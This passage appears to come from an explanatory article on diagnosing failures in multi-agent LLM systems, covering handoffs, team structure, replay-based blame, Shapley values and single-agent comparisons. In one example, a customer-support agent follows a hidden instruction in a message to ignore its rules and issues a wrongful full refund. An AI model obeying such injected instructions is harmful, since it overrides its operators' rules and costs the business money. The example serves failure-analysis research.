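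Part of that 7–40% comes from how the measure works, because in a fully connected team the identifier can go straight to the agent that needs it, with few chances to lose it. Mazumder and colleagues also wrote each task for a particular layout, so the tasks differ between layouts too, although the pattern remained when they balanced the tasks by subject and complexity. They didn't check whether losing the identifier made a team more likely to fail its task.

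The comparison between chains and converging layouts is more informative, because both require agents to forward information. A handoff in a converging layout lost the identifier 1.6 to 5 times as often as a handoff in a chain. In one example, a configuration manager specifies a verified software version and a security auditor names a different one. The deployment engineer merges their instructions into a valid file that omits the verified version.

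The ratio was 5 for Qwen and 1.6 for Llama. Qwen did much better in chains than at merge points, which suggests the arrangement caused most of its losses. Llama often lost the identifier in every layout that required forwarding, which looks more like a weakness in the model. A developer can make the same comparison by moving one model between positions and seeing whether it fails in all of them or only in one.

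Mazumder and colleagues conclude that more capable models cannot replace a better structure. Their results are more mixed, because the best model kept most of the information while using the same layouts the others used.

### Organising the same model differently

In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) kept the model the same and changed how the agents were organised. They tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a set of research-level mathematics questions. Independent agents solved 35% of them, a team of four solved 57%, and a phased organisation solved 78%. The phased organisation explores alternative approaches and has a team check each promising answer, whereas a simpler system tends to stick to one line of reasoning.

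All the agents ran on the same model, so replacing a weak model can't explain the gain. A developer who saw only the 35% might well have concluded that the model wasn't good enough for these problems.

The three percentages correspond to 8, 13 and 18 of the 23 problems. Each five-problem step could be chance, but the ten-problem difference between the lowest and highest probably isn't. However, exploring alternatives and checking answers both take computation, so some of the 43-point gain may come from doing more work rather than from organising it better.

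Lattimer and colleagues also had ten agents work on a benchmark called ProgramLab, either as one group or as separate teams. The better structure scored up to 13 points higher, but which one was better depended on the task. A developer therefore can't assume that an arrangement that worked best elsewhere will work best on a new task.

### Changing one thing at a time

The most reliable way to find the cause is to change one thing, run the system again on many tasks and see whether end-to-end accuracy rises. Each of the three causes calls for a different change:

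| Suspected cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | Run that role on a stronger model | The other agents and all the handoffs |
| Lossy handoff | Give the next agent the original task and all earlier outputs in full | Every model and role |
| Unsuitable division of labour | Give the whole task to one agent, or divide it differently | The model and the total budget |

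By definition, identifying a limiting agent requires knowing how much the final result depends on its role. Replacing that agent and rerunning the system measures this directly, and AgentOpt, for example, automates such replacements. But a successful upgrade doesn't prove that the old agent was at fault. In the cinema example, a stronger second agent might fix the handoff by writing fuller notes, but an instruction to pass on the original question would have fixed it for almost nothing. It makes sense to try the cheap change to the handoff first.

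Sometimes a developer instead wants to know what went wrong in one particular run. The developer could ask a language model to read the record and name the faulty step, but the best accuracy on Who&When, a benchmark for this task, is only about 14%, according to *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026). Shah's alternative is to go back to a step, have the agent redo it and let the run continue. Repeating this many times shows how often the run would still have failed.

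Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund does the harm, but the mistake is the decision one step earlier.

Replaying a failed run from one step also reruns every later step, so a harmless step can look at fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent makes the wrong decision 30% of the time and otherwise works perfectly. If the developer replays a failed run from the decision, it fails again 30% of the time. Replaying it from the harmless look-up gives the same rate, because the agent then makes the decision again. Both replays lower the failure rate by 70 percentage points. If the developer replays only the issuing of the refund, the run fails every time, because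 the wrong decision stands.

Shah solves this by blaming the *point of commitment*, the latest step at which a new attempt still has a statistically clear effect. In the example, that step is the decision, which is the right one to blame.

The rule's answer can depend on how many times the developer replays the run. Suppose the agent also has a one in ten chance of stopping when it is about to issue a wrongful refund. A developer using the rule might miss such a small effect in twenty replays and so blame the decision. After several hundred replays, the developer would detect the effect and blame the step that issues the refund, although the decision still matters far more.

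Subtracting the results of successive steps avoids this problem. The run now fails 27% of the time when replayed from the decision and 90% when replayed from the refund. Remaking the decision therefore accounts for 63 points of the improvement, and retrying the refund accounts for 10. The look-up accounts for none, because replaying from there also gives 27%. This calculation is close to the measure of progress that Setlur and colleagues propose for reasoning steps.

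Replaying also misses agents that make the same mistake every time. If the second agent always assumes a full refund, rerunning it gives the same result, so the test doesn't identify it as the cause. To find the fault, the developer would have to insert a correct output at that step or use another model. Shah's software can do both, but when it switches models, it does so for all later steps too, so an improvement could come from any of those steps.

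Shah tested the method on artificial cases with a known cause, and it found the right step. That is a sensible first check, but it doesn't show how well the method works on real failures. Replaying is also impractical when a step has real consequences, such as sending money, unless the developer can simulate the tools.

### When a failure takes two agents

Some failures have no single cause. Suppose a checker reviews the cinema answer at the end. The answer is wrong only if the second agent misreads the refund and the checker is too careless to catch the mistake.

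Testing one agent at a time gives contradictory results here. Repairing either agent in the failed run removes the whole failure, so each seems 100% responsible. But introducing either agent's failure alone into a successful run does no harm, so each also seems 0% responsible.

The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result, resolves this by averaging over every order in which the failures could occur. Let *v* be the chance of a wrong answer for a given set of failures, with U for the understanding agent and C for the checker. Then *v*(none) = *v*(U) = *v*(C) = 0 and *v*(U, C) = 1. If U fails before C, U's failure adds nothing. If C fails before U, U's failure adds the whole harm. The understanding agent's share is therefore

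½ × [*v*(U) − *v*(none)] + ½ × [*v*(U, C) − *v*(C)] = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½

and the checker gets the other half.

Shah tested this on an artificial run that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. The exact shares are 0.455 for each of the two, which add up to 0.91 instead of 1 because the run would still fail 9% of the time if the agent took both steps again.

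A developer shouldn't necessarily spend equally on two agents that share the blame equally. In the cinema example, repairing either agent prevents the failure, so the developer should repair whichever costs less to fix. Shapley values explain a failure after the fact, but the gain from improving each agent by itself is more useful for deciding where to spend the next dollar.

Exact Shapley values also require many more runs as agents are added, because the developer has to test every combination of agents many times. Four agents have 16 combinations and twelve have 4,096. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) adds that the results are unstable, since removing an agent changes what all the later agents read and how they respond.

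Their alternative uses a single run. A language model traces each part of the final answer back to the statements that support it, and the method divides the credit among the agents that made those statements. In a medical question-answering system with three agents, this needed 85.7% fewer model calls than computing exact Shapley values and ranked the agents similarly (a rank correlation of 0.81). But an agent that contributes little to the text can still do a lot of damage when it fails, as Jiang, Zhu and Zhu also found. For example, a checker could approve a wrong answer in one word.

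### Using the agents' own confidence

Gao and colleagues propose a cheaper way to find what they call the critical agent, the one that holds back the system. Each agent states its confidence from 1 to 10 along with its output. If *c* is an agent's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and *Q* is 1 when the system's final answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the agent's score is the sum over all tasks of

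*Q* × *c* + (1 − *Q*) × (1 − *c*)

An agent with a confidence of 0.9 gets 0.9 points if the final answer is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. The developer upgrades the agent with the lowest score.

They tested this on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with three solvers from the Llama, GPT and Gemini families. In one test, all three solvers started with older or smaller models and the budget allowed one upgrade. In another, all three started with better models and one had to be downgraded. The method made the best choice both times.

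That is encouraging and comes closer to a test of premise 2 than anything in the WORC paper, because Gao and colleagues compared the effect of changing each agent in turn. But picking at random would also get both choices right one time in nine. The upgrades also weren't equally large. Llama went from 8 to 70 billion parameters, for instance, while Gemini moved from version 1.5 to 2.0. The score measures only the current agent, so it can't account for how much better the replacement is.

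A more basic problem with the formula is that every agent shares the same final result, so the scores differ only through the agents' stated confidence. Suppose the system is right on 40% of tasks. An agent that always states 0.9 averages 0.42 points and one that always states 0.5 averages 0.50, even if the confident agent solves far more problems. The method may therefore identify the most overconfident agent instead of the weakest. WORC's weights avoid this by using a judge's scores, but a judge can reward steps that only look good.

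Gao and colleagues also argue more generally that a critical agent with the hardest part of the task limits most systems. Their evidence is that a team and a single agent both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of examples. This fits their explanation, but it would also happen if some questions were easy for the shared model and others too hard, even if no particular agent limited the system.

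### Is a team needed at all?

Unlike tests of individual agents, those comparisons with a single agent can show that the best repair may be to remove the team. Gao and colleagues found that the advantage of teams shrank as models improved. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, a team beat a single agent by 16 points in the original results with ChatGPT, but by only 1.2 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash. AIME was an exception, with 38.3% for the team and 25.0% for the single agent, but the team used about 20 times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't show whether the team or the extra computation helped.

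*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with multi-agent systems under the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. It tests four models on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. In the sequential team, a planner divides the question into steps, a series of workers answers them and a final agent combines the results. In the debate, two agents answer and criticise each other, and a third decides. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

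| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

At budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single agent has the best average, although its lead over the debate is under a point at the two largest budgets. It also used fewer thinking tokens than the teams, since no system had to use its full budget.

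Tran and Kiela explain the result with the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that a single agent can read and *M* the messages that agents write on the basis of *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising a text can't add information about the answer, so a perfect reader of the whole text does at least as well as a perfect reader of the messages. Real models are not perfect readers, though, and a good summary may help a model that would otherwise overlook the important sentence.

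The researchers state two exceptions. The teams did better with a limit of 100 tokens, at which the models hardly reason at all. The sequential team also did better when they damaged the text severely, by masking 70% of the tokens or replacing them with random ones, but it had no clear advantage when they deleted tokens or added irrelevant sentences.

Tran and Kiela's results contain another possible exception. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate beat the single agent at every budget, for example by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. Tran and Kiela use a lenient standard for ties, counting two systems as tied if their 95% confidence intervals overlap. If they used the same 1,175 questions as for two of the other models, the gap is about two and a half standard errors, so debate may really be better there. Asking the single agent to analyse the question at more length before answering raised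 its score to 45.5%, which removes most of the gap.

The study covers only questions with short answers and no tools, so it provides little evidence about long programming jobs. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with a main agent that delegates to parallel sub-agents, on the task of building a whole program from a description. On randomly chosen tasks, the sub-agents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost up to 3.8 times as much.

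The gain from using a team was larger on hard tasks, but with GPT-5.6 Sol, a single agent recovered most of it at a fraction of the cost when given one extra sentence of instruction to try out a working reference version of the program first. A fair comparison therefore needs a single agent with good instructions. Sub-agents still helped when a long session had stopped making progress, or when the task benefited from code in many small parts.

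Anthropic gives similar advice to companies. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) recommends folding many planners, routers and specialist sub-agents back into the main agent, which then loads instructions and tools as it needs them. In several companies' systems, a single agent of this kind often gave better results than a team of sub-agents, frequently at lower cost and with less delay. Anthropic would keep sub-agents in three situations:

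- One agent's performance measurably declines because its context has become too long.
- Several tasks need to run in parallel, each with a fresh context that the system can discard afterwards.
- One agent has trouble choosing among its tools, or its instructions conflict.

According to a German summary, KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), one customer measured about twice the speed after the change. The summary also lists as a problem that each department tests its own sub-agent and nobody measures the overall result. Such tests can identify a weak agent, but not which agent limits the overall result. Anthropic doesn't name the customers, and they aren't a random sample of companies, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled comparisons.

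A single agent is not always enough. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal, computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. For a job of that size, the practical question is how to organise many agents.

### One budget spent five ways

A developer can test several of these explanations at once by spending the same extra money in different ways. In an example with invented prices and scores, a pipeline has four agents on the same model. Each agent run costs 1 cent, including the cost of the judge when there are several attempts. The plain pipeline costs 4 cents per task and solves 70% of tasks. Each alternative has a budget of 8 cents per task.

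The table shows how the scores might look if one agent is weak, and how they might look if the arrangement is at fault.

| How to spend 8 cents per task | Score if one agent is weak | Score if the arrangement is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Even: one extra attempt for every agent | 74% | 72% |
| Weak first: two extra attempts for each of the two weakest agents | 76% | 72% |
| Strong first: two extra attempts for each of the two strongest agents | 71% | 72% |
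| Better model: a 5-cent model for the weakest agent | 78% | 73% |
| One agent: the original model does the whole task with 8 cents | 73% | 78% |

Comparing "weak first" with "strong first", the control missing from the WORC paper, shows whether it matters which agents get the extra attempts. Comparing "weak first" with the better model shows whether extra attempts or a more capable model is more worthwhile. If the single agent wins by several points, the developer should question the arrangement before trying to improve any of its agents.

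A pipeline can have both a weak agent and a bad arrangement. "Weak first" might beat the even spread by two points while the single agent beats both. A developer who had tested only the first two would spend money on the team's weakest agent without learning that the single agent does better than the team.

Comparing these five options can't show whether the problem is handoffs that lose information or a bad division of labour, because using a single agent removes both. A sixth option would keep the four agents but give each one the original task and all earlier outputs in full, with the cost of the extra reading included in the 8 cents. If this option does as well as the single agent, the handoffs were probably the problem.

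The developer should identify the weakest agents by checking how often each does its step correctly when given correct input. This check should use different tasks from the ones used to measure improvement. Otherwise, an agent that happened to do badly on those tasks would count as weak and then seem to improve by luck.

The number of tasks depends on how often two options give different results. Suppose both run on the same tasks, *D* is the share of tasks that exactly one of them solves, and *d* is the difference in accuracy that the developer wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

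*n* = 7.85 × *D* / *d*²

tasks. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. For a realistic *D*, one can look at Tran and Kiela, whose single agent and sequential team differed on 13% of MuSiQue questions with one model and 17% with another. With *D* = 15% and a difference of two points, *n* = 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.02², or about 2,900 tasks. A difference of five points needs only about 470.

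Using different tasks for each option would be much less efficient, requiring about 6,000 tasks per option to distinguish 80% from 82%. Comparing "weak first" with all four alternatives also increases the risk of a false positive. The standard correction, dividing the 5% significance threshold by four, raises the requirement from 2,900 to about 4,200 tasks, each run under all five options. At 8 cents per run, the test would cost about $1,700.

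Many experiments on multi-agent systems use only 40 to 200 tasks. That is enough to detect a large effect, such as the harm from a chair that can't run its team, but far too few to detect an advantage of two points. The WORC experiments probably covered about 5,700 questions in total, which would have been enough to test "strong first" as well.
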